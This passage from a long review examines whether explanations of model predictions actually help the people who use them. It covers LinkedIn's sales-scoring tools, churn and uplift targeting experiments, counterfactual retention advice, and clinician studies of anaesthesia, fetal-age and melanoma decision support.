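Some of the settings let the data scientists put usefulness ahead of faithfulness to the model. They can hide a sentence if the figure changed by less than 10%, lower the rank of a feature that predicts well but means little to a salesperson, or add a fact that the model never used. The finished sentence gives the customer's figures but not their weight in the prediction. Some wording also confused sales staff, who couldn't tell whether "Distinct countries of job posts changed value" meant the countries of the people viewing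 the posts or the countries where the employer was looking for candidates. The developers rewrote such templates in working sessions with the staff.

The sentences therefore also work as a short briefing on the customer. One salesperson said that finding all that information would have taken a long time. Another said that most of the accounts were already familiar, though perhaps not for the reasons given. Both comments describe a real benefit, but staff could get much of it from a well-designed page of customer facts, without a model.

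### What the 8.08% measures

In LinkedIn's test, each director saw scores with explanations for a random half of their customers and no scores for the rest. LinkedIn balanced the halves by customer size, sales segment and region. It randomised customers rather than directors because giving useful scores to only some directors could have affected their sales and pay. The test ran for six months with about 4,500 customers in each group, and the directors knew about the arrangement.

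For each customer, Jena and colleagues divided the renewal bookings by the renewal target. The average ratio was 8.08% higher for customers with scores, counting only directors who had opened the tool at least once. They describe this as an increase in renewal bookings, but an average of ratios gives small customers as much weight as large ones, so the rise in total revenue may have been larger or smaller than 8.08%. The average could also rise because more customers stayed or because customers bought more, and the paper does not report churn separately. It also gives no margin of error.

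The same directors served both groups of customers and had limited time, so part of the 8.08% difference may come from directors moving time from customers without scores to customers with them. Suppose each half would have reached 100% of its target without the tool. If directors moved some of their time to the customers with scores, those might reach 104% and the others 96%. The difference would be 8.3%, although the company gained nothing overall. How much of the 8.08% arose this way cannot be determined from the published figures.

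Jena and colleagues considered showing random scores for the control customers, as a placebo, but rejected the idea as unfair to the directors. They could instead have shown real scores without explanations, which would have isolated the effect of the explanations without giving directors false scores.

Once every director had the tool for all customers, another randomised test was impossible. Jena and colleagues then compared 280 sales staff who went from occasional to regular use with 596 who remained occasional users. They matched the two groups on factors such as region, length of service and customer size, and checked that their earlier results had been similar. The regular users' renewal ratio was 20.4% higher. But the regular users chose to use the tool more, and someone who starts checking scores regularly may also start preparing better for calls. Both groups also had access to the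 scores and the explanations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanations.

### Tests of CrystalCandle itself

The CrystalCandle paper is the natural place to look for a test of the explanations alone. Yang and colleagues ran several comparisons, each over three months, with alerts that suggested selling more to a customer:

| Staff saw | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
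| Model-based alerts with explanations, learning products | Rule-based alerts | Alerts clicked | 5.9% against 2.4% |
| Model-based alerts with explanations, hiring products | Rule-based alerts | Alerts clicked | 2.3% against 1.7% |
| Explained alerts for job slots | No alerts | Successful sales opportunities | 17.0% against 14.0% |
| Explained alerts for recruiter licences | No alerts | Successful sales opportunities | 9.6% against 5.9% |

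None of these comparisons included alerts that gave the model's prediction without an explanation. The older alerts followed simple rules, such as flagging a customer whose job views had risen by more than 10%, so the old and new alerts differed in both their text and the customers they flagged. Staff may have clicked more because the model picked better customers.

The sales results come from randomised tests that again split each salesperson's customers, but they are statistically weak. If the alerts had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one for job slots about 8% of the time, and one at least as large as that for recruiter licences about 21% of the time. The pandemic hiring freeze also reduced the number of recruiter sales. The success rate is a share of the opportunities that staff opened, and an alert may change how many they open. Yang and colleagues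 name churn and lost revenue as the measures for churn alerts, but publish results only for alerts aimed at selling more.

They also surveyed a small group of sales staff. Ten replied and gave the recommendations an average of 3.5 out of 5 for helpfulness.

### LinkedIn's 2025 system

*Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI* (Zhao, Jena and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that changes most parts of the process at once. It uses uplift models, which estimate how much a sales contact would change the outcome, and suggests whether to raise a customer's engagement, prevent churn or sell more. Its explanations come from templates or a large language model.

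The language model adds its own interpretation to the attribution. In one example, it describes a rise from 18 to 24 in an unnamed measure as a sign of "a high level of engagement and receptivity from the target audience". The attribution is evidence only that the measure mattered to the prediction. A salesperson who repeats the interpretation to the customer is relying on the language model's guess about what the number means.

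Zhao and colleagues judged a randomised test infeasible, partly because of sales quotas and pressure to meet revenue goals, so they compared the change in results for customers of North American sales staff, who had the system, with the change for similar customers elsewhere. Between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, the ratio of renewal and add-on bookings to the renewal target improved by 59.96% relative to the comparison group (p = 0.018). Placebo tests on earlier periods supported the assumption that the two groups had followed similar trends. However, the method cannot separate the system's effect from that of anything else that changed only in North America in early 2024, such as the local economy or a new sales policy. Even if the system produced the whole gain, the explanations were only one part of what changed.

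The paper reports churn figures from a simulation on six months of past data. Of the accounts the system flagged for churn, 55% left without sales contact, and sales contact retained 50%. If the first figure covers accounts that nobody contacted and the second covers those that staff did contact, 45% stayed without contact and 50% stayed with it. The gap is small, and staff may have contacted the customers they thought they could save.

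In a survey covering more than 142 accounts, 86% of responses about the explanations were favourable. Sales staff reported that the top reasons matched the signals they already looked for. Zhao and colleagues consider this a strength of the system because it builds trust, but a reason staff already had in mind is unlikely to change whom they call.

### Support staff at a medical device maker

*System Design for a Data-driven and Explainable Customer Sentiment Monitor* (Nguyen, Foerstel and colleagues, 2021) describes a different kind of tool, which helps support staff find unhappy customers before a complaint grows. A manufacturer uses it to monitor thousands of high-end medical devices. Each week, a model uses ten weeks of machine logs and service records to estimate the chance that the customer's case will escalate within two weeks. Escalation means that the company flags the case for special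 attention, which is a warning sign but doesn't mean that the customer has left.

An employee picks a high-risk customer from a table and sees the SHAP values for that prediction. The employee can then select a feature with a large SHAP value to see its history, which might show a repair ticket open for weeks or a recurring fault, and follow a link to the detailed records. Used this way, the SHAP values only need to guide the employee to the records that show what is wrong, and don't have to identify why the customer is unhappy.

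Nguyen and colleagues estimate that five employees could prevent 48.61% of escalations in a year by spending an hour a week each with the tool. They assume that one person can look at ten customers an hour, so five people can cover the model's 50 highest-risk customers each week. Those customers included 48.61% of the escalations in the test year, so the estimate counts every escalation the model finds as prevented. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure what employees decided, or whether fewer cases escalated after the tool went into use.

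The model also partly predicts which customers the company will single out, because managers decide by hand which cases to escalate and limited service capacity keeps the weekly number roughly constant. Its SHAP values may therefore reflect the company's habits as well as the customers' experience.

Choosing a model that was easier to explain slightly reduced accuracy. A version that combined separate models for logs and service records caught 50.0% of escalations, but Nguyen and colleagues recommended the version that caught 48.61% because meaningful SHAP values were easier to compute for it.

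### Proposals tested without staff

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* (Gaddamwar, 2026) describes how a telephone company could put explained scores into its customer-management software. The design sorts customers into three risk levels and finds the three features that contribute most to each prediction. A table links those features to an offer. For example, a new customer on a monthly contract gets a discounted annual contract, and a customer without technical support gets a free 60-day trial. The retention specialist sees the risk level, three reasons in plain language and the suggested offer.

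Gaddamwar projects that contacting the riskiest fifth of customers would preserve $199,000 to $319,000 per campaign. The calculation uses a public dataset of 7,043 customers. The riskiest fifth contains 1,408 customers, about 937 of whom are going to leave. If a quarter of those 937 accept an offer and each is worth $850 over the next year, the company keeps about $199,000. If 40% accept, it keeps about $319,000. Gaddamwar calls these figures illustrative because they depend on assumed acceptance rates.

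This calculation does not use the explanations. A list of the same 1,408 customers without explanations would give the same totals at the same acceptance rate, just as a list without explanations would include the same share of escalations at the device maker. Gaddamwar would need evidence that offers based on the explanations persuade more customers before crediting the explanations with any of the money. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the offers, including those to the 471 or so customers who would have stayed anyway.

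Kim, Park and Cho (2026), in *CARRE*, use the same public dataset and have a language model explain to the agent, in two or three sentences, why an action suits the customer. Four people rated these explanations on four criteria, but they agreed so little that Kim and colleagues discarded the ratings. Agreement ranged from 0.003 to 0.175 across the criteria, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

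Kim and colleagues instead used two language models to rate the explanations, and the ratings were high. But both models also gave full marks to an explanation built on the wrong reason. The customer had been on a monthly contract for three months, which counts as contract risk under the study's rules, but the system labelled the case as low engagement and generated a fluent argument for a one-year contract on that basis. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the ratings as a measure of surface quality. The same caution applies to LinkedIn's satisfaction surveys, since a persuasive explanation can please readers even if it is wrong.

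### Why staff are missing from the research

Most churn research studies the model and not how staff use it. *Customer Churn Prediction* (2025), a systematic review, covers 240 studies from 2020 to 2024 and examines 61 in depth. It records techniques, measures of predictive performance such as accuracy and AUC, and technical difficulties. It concludes that explainable methods have seen limited use in practice. Gaddamwar likewise observes that churn papers with SHAP or LIME typically go no further than presenting charts of important features.

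Ekanayake and De Alwis (2025), in *Explainability, risk modeling, and segmentation based customer churn analytics for personalized retention*, apply TreeSHAP to an online shop's customer data and find that complaints raise the predicted risk. They infer that handling complaints first should bring immediate results, but don't test this with staff or customers. *Customer Churn Prediction Model using Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) states that explainability improves the retention rate, based on a model and plots of its SHAP values. *Harnessing value from data science in business* (2021) gives a clear but hypothetical example of the intended use, in which a bank's call-centre agent sees that age is the main reason a customer might buy life insurance and therefore talks about entering a new stage of life.

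Churn research isn't unusual in this respect. Suh, Smith and colleagues searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 128, or 0.7%, included any kind of human study (*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, 2025). A keyword search will miss some human studies, but probably not enough to change the conclusion that they are rare.

A proper test in retention would also be slow and need many customers. Sales at LinkedIn take three to six months to close. An explanation probably adds less than the whole tool, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many customers. LinkedIn's randomised test of job-slot alerts was too small to establish even a gain of three percentage points from the alert and its explanation together.

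A company could start with a cheaper test using old customer records. It could show some retention staff only the score and others the score with its explanation, then compare their forecasts with what the customers did. The fraud analysts in the first section reviewed past payments in much the same way. This test would show whether explanations help staff identify customers who are about to leave, but not whether a better-informed call persuades those customers to stay.

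## Does the reason for a churn score tell the agent what to do?

The reason for a churn score usually doesn't tell the agent what to do. It lists the facts that led a model to predict that a customer will leave, but the agent needs to know what would make the customer stay. A fact can predict leaving very well without causing it. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, uses an invented subscription business to show how much a fact's predictive value can differ from its causal effect. Scott Lundberg, one of the co-authors, also led the 2020 paper.

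### Why customers who report bugs renew more often

Dillon and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers, so they knew what caused each renewal. They trained a model to predict renewal from eight features: the discount, advertising spending, monthly usage, time since the last upgrade, bugs reported, sales calls, interactions with the customer and the state of the economy. The model had no data on how much a customer needed the product or how many bugs the customer had actually encountered.

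According to SHAP, the discount, advertising spending and reported bugs mattered most. Customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, and customers with larger discounts were less likely to. The odd result for bugs arises in four steps:

1. Customers who need the product use it more.
2. The more they use it, the more bugs they meet.
3. They also report a larger share of those bugs.
4. Their need for the product makes them much more likely to renew.

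The published code gives the formula for each step. Take two customers who score −1 and +1 for need, on a scale where most customers fall between −2 and 2. With everything else at a middle value, the formulas give roughly these figures:

| | Low need | High need |
|---|---|---|
| Days with some use | 43% | 57% |
| Bugs met | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Share of bugs reported | 27% | 73% |
| Bugs reported | 0.2 | 0.8 |
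| Discount | 31% | 19% |
| Chance of renewal | 6% | 43% |

The high-need customer reports about four times as many bugs and is about seven times as likely to renew. Yet each extra bug lowers that customer's chance of renewal by about 0.4 percentage points, and reporting the bug doesn't change that chance. Bug reports predict renewal because they are a sign of need, which the model can't observe. The attribution describes the model correctly, and the model is fine for forecasting revenue, but increasing bugs or bug reports would not help keep customers.

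The discount is more dangerous because the wrong conclusion sounds reasonable. Sales staff in the simulation give larger discounts to customers who seem less interested, so a large discount is a sign of low need. An agent who reads that the discount raised a customer's risk might withdraw it, even though giving the high-need customer a 31% discount instead of 19% would raise the chance of renewal by about one percentage point.

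### When an attribution matches a causal effect

SHAP did capture the true effect of the economy. In the simulation, the economy varies independently of everything else that affects renewal, including factors missing from the data, so its link with renewal reflects only its own effect. But no agent can change the economy. The things a company can change, such as discounts, usually depend on what staff already believe about the customer, unless the company assigns them at random.

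Checking the model's features for overlap does not catch every misleading attribution. Discounts and bug reports overlapped little with the other measured features, but their attributions were still misleading because both depended on customers' need for the product, which was not measured. Dillon and colleagues note that finding such hidden causes takes knowledge of the business.

A company can adjust for common causes that are in its data. Advertising had no effect on renewal in the simulation, but the model used it as a predictor because the company advertised more to heavy users and to customers with a recent upgrade. Dillon and colleagues corrected this with double machine learning. They predicted both advertising and renewal from the other features, then tested whether the unexplained part of advertising was related to the unexplained part of renewal. They found no evidence of an effect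 (p = 0.85). The same method wrongly gave discounts a large negative effect because it could not adjust for need. To estimate the effect of discounts in that case, the company needs some random variation in them, ideally from an experiment.

### From risk to uplift

A company can run such an experiment on its own retention calls. The quantity it wants is the uplift, which is the change in an outcome that an intervention would cause for one customer. For a customer with features *x*, the uplift of a call is

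*u*(*x*) = P(leaves without a call | *x*) − P(leaves with a call | *x*),

so a positive number means that the call helps. Compare two customers:

| Customer | Risk without a call | Risk with a call | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Suppose a churn model ranks customer A as the most likely to leave, but calling 100 customers like A prevents two departures, while calling 100 like customer B prevents 15. B is the better customer to call, even if the explanation of A's score is accurate and gives the agent plenty to talk about.

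Ranking customers by risk would work if a call removed the same share of everyone's risk. A call that cut every risk by a tenth would have an uplift of 0.06 for A and 0.03 for B. In this example, the call removes about 3% of A's risk and half of B's, and the agent can't tell that from a churn score.

*Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (2022) uses "lost causes" for customers who will leave whatever the company does, and "sleeping dogs" for those who leave because the company contacted them. If a retention desk is judged by how many of the customers it contacts stay, it has an incentive to call "sure things", who would have stayed anyway. Customers also differ in value. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* proposes ranking them by the extra profit from an intervention, minus its cost. A customer worth ten times as much as another can be the better one to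 call, even if the call is less likely to change whether they stay.

A company can't observe the uplift for a single customer, because each customer either gets the call or doesn't. It has to call a random group, compare them with similar customers it didn't call, and model how the difference varies with customers' features.

### An offer that drove customers away

Customers who spend more than their phone plan covers are more likely to leave, so overspending could well be listed as the main reason for a high churn score. The obvious response is to offer them a plan that would save them money. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) reports an experiment that tested this offer at a South American mobile phone company. The experiment used no churn scores or explanations, but it shows what can happen when a company acts on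 a plausible reason for leaving.

The experiment covered 64,147 customers who would have paid less on a larger plan in each of the previous three months. On average they spent $76 a month above their plan's allowance. The researchers randomly assigned 54,089 of them to receive a phone call recommending a larger plan, with $15 of extra credit a month for three months if they accepted. The other 10,058 got no call. Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers assigned to a call left, compared with 6.4% of those who got no call. The difference amounts to roughly 1,900 additional departures among the customers assigned to a call.

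Ascarza and colleagues suggest that the call overcame customers' inertia by prompting them to look at alternatives, including other companies. Even those who turned down the offer later changed plans more often than the control group, 8.2% against 6.5%, and the gap remained after adjusting for measured differences between the groups. The call may also have drawn attention to past overspending. The call did more harm among customers whose spending was falling (4.6 points) than among those whose spending was rising (2.4 points). The data fit both explanations, although the researchers couldn't see whether the customers who left had joined a competitor.

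The effect varied widely between customers. The researchers looked at four groups of about 2,565 customers each, taken from the extremes of overspending and of variation in monthly spending:

| Overspending | Variation in spending | Left without a call | Left after a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| High | Low | 7.5% | 9.3% |
| Low | High | 7.3% | 15.0% |
| High | High | 6.8% | 14.3% |

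Without a call, customers in all four groups left at similar rates, so ranking the groups by risk would barely have separated them. But the call roughly doubled the departure rate in the two groups with variable spending. The differences in the other two groups are small enough to be due to chance, so the apparent benefit in the top row would have to be tested in another experiment.

These results don't show that contacting customers is harmful in general. In another campaign, the same company texted customers an offer of a cheaper handset in return for an 18-month contract. Among those who declined, 0.54% left within three months, compared with 0.41% of customers who got no message, but the difference was not statistically significant.

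### Targeting the customers who respond

In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) used two field experiments to study which customers a company should contact. In one, a North American membership organisation added a gift to its renewal letters. In the other, a Middle Eastern mobile phone company texted customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up their accounts. Both experiments assigned the offer at random. Ascarza used a random forest, another method built on decision trees, to estimate how each customer's response depended on past behaviour and other records, and then compared targeting the most responsive customers with targeting those most likely to leave.

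Targeting by response cut churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points relative to targeting by risk, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*. In some cases, contacting the customers at highest risk increased churn. Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* that these comparisons are simulations based on data from the two experiments. The companies did not run the two targeting rules side by side. The simulations are still informative because the offer was randomly assigned, so each rule's target group includes customers who received it and customers who did not.

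Other cases support the same conclusion, though the gap between the two rules varies. *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020) describes a mobile phone company with annual churn of 9%. Churn rose to 10% when the company made an offer to all its customers, but fell to 7.8% when it used uplift to choose 30% of them. *Segment Discovery* (2024) analyses a randomised experiment with retention messages. Messages chosen by uplift went to only 6.5% of customers, yet the retention rate was 2.35% higher, in relative terms, than with messages to everyone with a low retention score, and 3.9% higher than with no messages. These figures imply that targeting by score raised retention by about 1.5% over sending nothing, less than half the gain from targeting by uplift. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025), which reports the same 2.35% gain for a subscription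 shopping service, adds that some groups of customers reacted badly to the messages.

Uplift is a difference between two risks, which is harder to estimate than either risk alone. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) examines this problem in an experiment that encouraged more than 53,000 students to renew their financial-aid applications early. In one year, reminders to everyone raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points from a base of 37%. Targeting the students least likely to file was detrimental, and targeting those in the middle worked best. The preferred policy combined ordinary predictions with estimates of the reminder's effect, and achieved about 75% of the benefit by contacting half the students. A retention team could similarly use churn scores to help choose whom to call, once an experiment has shown how customers with different scores respond.

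### Explaining the uplift instead of the risk

If churn is the wrong thing to explain, a company could apply SHAP to an uplift model. The life-insurance script in *Harnessing value from data science in business* comes from such an explanation. The customer is a 31-year-old man with one child. His age contributes most to the predicted uplift from a marketing campaign, while his income and digital media spending lower it.

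The uplift estimate is a sound basis for deciding whether to call him if it comes from a good experiment. The suggested script needs separate evidence, because an uplift model estimates the effect of the campaign the company ran. If nobody in that campaign talked about new stages in life, the data don't show how well such a conversation works.

An experiment can randomise which customers get a call but not how old they are, so it can't show whether age itself affects how they respond. Customers aged 31 may respond well because many have just taken out a mortgage, in which case the agent should talk about the mortgage. If the model had no data on mortgages, SHAP would still attribute the predicted response to age.

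To choose a topic, the company could randomly assign topics to calls. Suppose calls about an open complaint lower the churn risk of customers like B by 0.15, and calls about price lower it by 0.04. The agent should then bring up the complaint, whatever the churn score is attributed to. This test needs more customers than a test of a single type of call, because each topic needs its own group.

### Counterfactuals limited to what the firm can change

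A counterfactual explanation looks closer to advice, because it names a change that would alter the prediction. *Customer-Centric Decision-Making with XAI and Counterfactual Explanations for Churn Mitigation* (2025) restricts the search to changes the business permits. For a customer with features *x* whom the model *f* expects to leave, the program looks for the smallest change Δ that satisfies

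*f*(*x* + Δ) = 0 and Δ ∈ *A*,

where 0 stands for a prediction that the customer will stay and *A* is the set of permitted changes. The program can't change a customer's gender. It can move the customer from a monthly to a two-year contract, or change the monthly charge within a set range.

This removes useless suggestions, but the condition applies to the model's prediction, and the customer may still leave. The study uses the same public telephone dataset as Gaddamwar's retention design. Customers with two-year contracts seldom leave in that data, but people who already intend to stay are more willing to sign one. The contract may therefore be partly a sign of loyalty, as bug reports were a sign of need. The paper acknowledges the objection that counterfactuals may reflect correlations and lead to ineffective decisions. The dataset covers customers' demographics, services, contracts and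 departures but not retention offers, so it can't show whether a suggested change would work.

A customer also has to agree to a two-year contract, so the company can only offer one. In the experiment by Ascarza and colleagues, only 828 (1.5%) of the 54,089 customers assigned to a call accepted the promotion. A counterfactual describes the customer after the change, but the company needs to know the effect of making the offer, including on customers who decline it.

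The size of the predicted improvement matters too. With the usual cut-off of 0.50, a change that lowers a customer's risk from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a success, while one that lowers it from 0.90 to 0.55 does not. Customers whom the model wrongly expects to stay get no suggestion, and the best of the study's six models missed 28% of the customers who left.

Tonati and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Ensembles for Interpretable Churn Prediction*, combine several counterfactual methods and let decision-makers adjust how the system scores the candidates. In experiments on benchmark datasets, this approach produced more consistent and useful counterfactuals, but such measures don't show whether customers stay.

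### A reason to ask about

A more modest defence is that an attribution gives the agent a hypothesis to check with the customer. This is useful because a conversation can bring out facts missing from the data. If a churn score is high partly because the customer has reported no bugs, the agent can ask what the customer still uses the product for. The agent may learn that the customer doesn't need it, which the model could not observe. Dillon and colleagues describe a similar check inside the company, where business partners explain the strange results for bugs and discounts.

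People are most likely to check a reason that looks strange, though. Dillon and colleagues point out that it seems plausible that more advertising increases renewals, so a company might discover the mistake only after spending the money. A customer probably couldn't correct it either, since few people know whether an advertisement kept them subscribed.

The conversation can also change the customer's mind. The agent has to ask about overspending to test the hypothesis, but the question may prompt the customer to start comparing prices, which the call was meant to prevent.

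Agents also may not learn from experience which reasons to act on. In the phone company's experiment, 5.9% of the customers who accepted the promotion left, slightly fewer than the 6.4% in the control group. An agent who followed up only the customers who accepted would have concluded that the calls worked. But customers chose whether to accept, and 10.1% of those who did not accept left.

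## Do explained predictions make doctors more accurate?

Doctors usually become more accurate when they see a good model's prediction. Adding an explanation changes their accuracy much less. In the studies that measured this effect separately, it ranged from a loss to a gain of about three percentage points.

### Prescience in a replay test

Lundberg and colleagues built and tested Prescience, the system that warns anaesthetists of hypoxaemia, using records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals over two years. They defined hypoxaemia as a blood oxygen saturation of 92% or lower. One model predicts before surgery whether hypoxaemia will occur at any point in the operation, using 3,797 features of the patient and the procedure. A second model, which produces the five-minute warnings, also uses readings from the monitors and the anaesthesia machine.

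The display shows the risk as a bar. Purple segments show features that raise the risk and green segments show features that lower it, ordered by size, with the largest labelled. Another view plots the segments over the operation, so the anaesthetist can see which ones grew when the risk jumped. In one recorded operation, the jump came mainly from a fall in tidal volume, and the patient later became hypoxaemic.

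In the replay test, the five anaesthetists judged 198 cases before surgery and 523 moments during it, and gave each a risk relative to normal, such as 3.4 for 3.4 times the normal risk. Each anaesthetist had Prescience's help with about half of the cases, so nobody judged the same case both with and without it. The average AUCs were:

| Prediction | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
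|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During surgery | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

An AUC of 0.60 means that, given one patient who became hypoxaemic and one who did not, the anaesthetists rated the first as the higher risk about 60% of the time. With help, they did so about 76% of the time. Both gains are very unlikely to be due to chance, so the help clearly augmented the anaesthetists' judgement.

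The model did better alone than the anaesthetists did with its help, so this is not complementary performance. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that when the anaesthetists moved their estimates away from the model's, they were more likely to be wrong than right.

That conclusion may not fully hold in the operating theatre, where the anaesthetist can see the patient and may know things the records leave out. Before the test, the researchers asked four anaesthetists which factors were most important before surgery. They put lung disease second and asthma fourth, but the hospitals' data captured neither well, and neither ranked as important in the model. An anaesthetist who knows that a patient has severe asthma may have good reason to overrule the score.

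When anaesthetists saw the model's predictions with explanations, their AUC moved about 70% of the way to the model's before surgery and 80% of the way during it. The study had no condition in which they saw the prediction alone, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the explanation. Anaesthetists who ignored the explanation and moved their estimates most of the way towards the model's prediction could have produced a similar result.

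There is also a plausible way the explanation could have helped. The researchers trained another model to imitate the anaesthetists' unaided judgements and found that recent oxygen readings counted for less in those judgements than in Prescience's predictions. An anaesthetist who keeps seeing oxygen readings among the main reasons for a prediction might start to give them more weight.

The paper's most striking figure is the estimate that Prescience could raise the share of hypoxaemic events anaesthetists anticipate from 15% to 30%. The researchers extrapolated this from the replay test and did not observe it in live surgery. They assumed that anaesthetists now foresee 15% of events while oxygen saturation is still at 95% or above, then applied the improvement from the test to that figure. Across 30 million operations a year in the United States, this gave 2.4 million more anticipated events.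 The researchers had also picked the test moments so that about a third came shortly before hypoxaemia. In ordinary work, an anaesthetist would have to keep watching the display through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong.

In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 doctors each judged ten real lung cancer cases, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. This study also had no prediction-only condition. The doctors' accuracy in predicting whether the disease would be controlled rose from 57% to 65%. They recognised 87% of the patients whose disease was controlled, up from 72%, but became slightly worse at recognising the others.

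### Adding the explanation as a separate step

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the explanation separately from the effect of the model's estimate. They asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Each participant judged 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart: alone, then with the model's estimate, then with the estimate and an explanation.

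The model compares parts of the new image with parts of images from its training data. The explanation on the screen showed the closest matches with heat maps, rather than a list of attributions. For example, a fetus is probably about 30 weeks old if its head looks like that of a 30-week fetus in the training data.

The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation. The further drop of 1.4 days could be due to chance (p = 0.6), but ten participants are too few to rule out a useful effect. The individual changes listed in the paper are compatible with an average effect between an improvement of about four and a half days and a worsening of nearly two. Participants always saw the explanation last, so practice may account for some of the difference.

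Individual results varied widely around the average. Six participants improved when they saw the explanations, two of them by 7.1 days, and four got worse, one of them by 4.6 days. One of the two who improved most wrote that the explanation helped them see which area the model was using. A participant whose error grew by 4.4 days lost interest in the algorithm's predictions and stopped looking at them. Participants who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, but age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit.

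Sonographers normally measure the fetal head and compare it with a growth chart, and none of those in the study had training in judging age by eye. That may have made them more willing to accept the model's estimate than they would be in familiar work.

Diagnosing melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is closer to dermatologists' ordinary work. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) designed explanations to match how dermatologists reason. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 images with the features that distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, and the model learned to find those features. It predicts melanoma if it detects at least two of them. The explanation names the features, such as black dots at the edge of the lesion, and outlines them in the image.

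In the test, 116 clinicians diagnosed from images alone, then with the prediction, then with both the prediction and the explanation. Balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles diagnosed correctly, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the prediction and to 73.2% with the explanation added. The second increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). After the explanation was added, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same.

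A follow-up by the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer gain. The group tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each and tracked their eye movements. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% when the dermatologists saw only the AI's prediction and 82.7% when they also saw its explanation (p = 0.013).

The researchers suggest three reasons for the difference from the 2024 study. The dermatologists only had to make a diagnosis, without rating their confidence and trust. The new model was more accurate. The explanation showed only the feature the model was most confident about, while the earlier one had listed every feature it detected, including doubtful ones. All three changed at once, so the study can't show which mattered.

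The gain of 2.8 percentage points amounts to about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. The dermatologists saw the explanations on their second look at the same images, and a second look might help by itself. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely because radiology studies show that doctors remember few of the images they have seen. But a doctor who has forgotten an image can still do better on the second round by being more attentive or more used to the task. A comparison group that saw only the predictions in both rounds would have shown whether the second look alone improved accuracy.

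The results of these studies can be set side by side:

| Task and measure | Doctors alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal age, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days | 9.4 days |
| Melanoma (2024), balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 81% |
| Melanoma (2025), balanced accuracy | – | 79.9% | 82.7% | 86.5% |

The last column is only a rough comparison, because the model's figures for melanoma come from all its test images, not the exact set that each doctor saw. In all three rows, the doctors with an explanation still did worse than the model, as the anaesthetists did.

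### When the prediction alone worked best

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared displays between groups, which avoids the problem of a fixed order. They assigned 153 primary care doctors at random to one of four displays:

- the prediction with the model's confidence in it;
- the same with a heat map of the image regions that mattered;
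- the same with similar images of the predicted disease;
- the same with a written explanation from GPT-4V, an early language model that could read images.

Each doctor saw 12 images of skin conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma, and entered up to three possible diagnoses. Without the model, the doctors' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. With the model, that share rose by 21.5 percentage points, and the share of cases where any of the three diagnoses was right rose from 16.1% to about 60%. The researchers had chosen the images so that about 79% of the model's predictions would be right, which means many doctors still put another diagnosis ahead of a correct prediction.

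The simplest display, which showed the prediction with its confidence level, raised the accuracy of the doctors' first diagnosis by an estimated 26 points, more than any display with an explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports the same finding from the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Because the simplest display included a confidence level, the finding doesn't show that a diagnosis alone would help as much.

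Xu and colleagues ran an easier test with 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanomas from moles, and the ranking was reversed. Written explanations raised accuracy by 7.7 points and the prediction alone by 4.8. But every participant saw ten correct predictions and two wrong ones, so anything that made people follow the model more often would have raised their accuracy. The figures fit that interpretation:

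| Display | Change when the model was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

If people responded the same way to a less accurate model, the written explanation would lose its advantage once the model was right in fewer than about 58% of cases. The explanation therefore improved accuracy by persuading people more strongly, not by helping them judge when to believe the model.

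Some of the dermatologists' gain may have a similar source. In the 753 cases with eye-tracking data, they agreed with the model 658 times when they saw explanations and 644 times when they saw only predictions. When a model is usually right, agreeing with it more often tends to produce more correct diagnoses. Finding out whether explanations help doctors reject wrong predictions requires separate tests, some of them with deliberately faulty models.

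### Trust, confidence and acceptance

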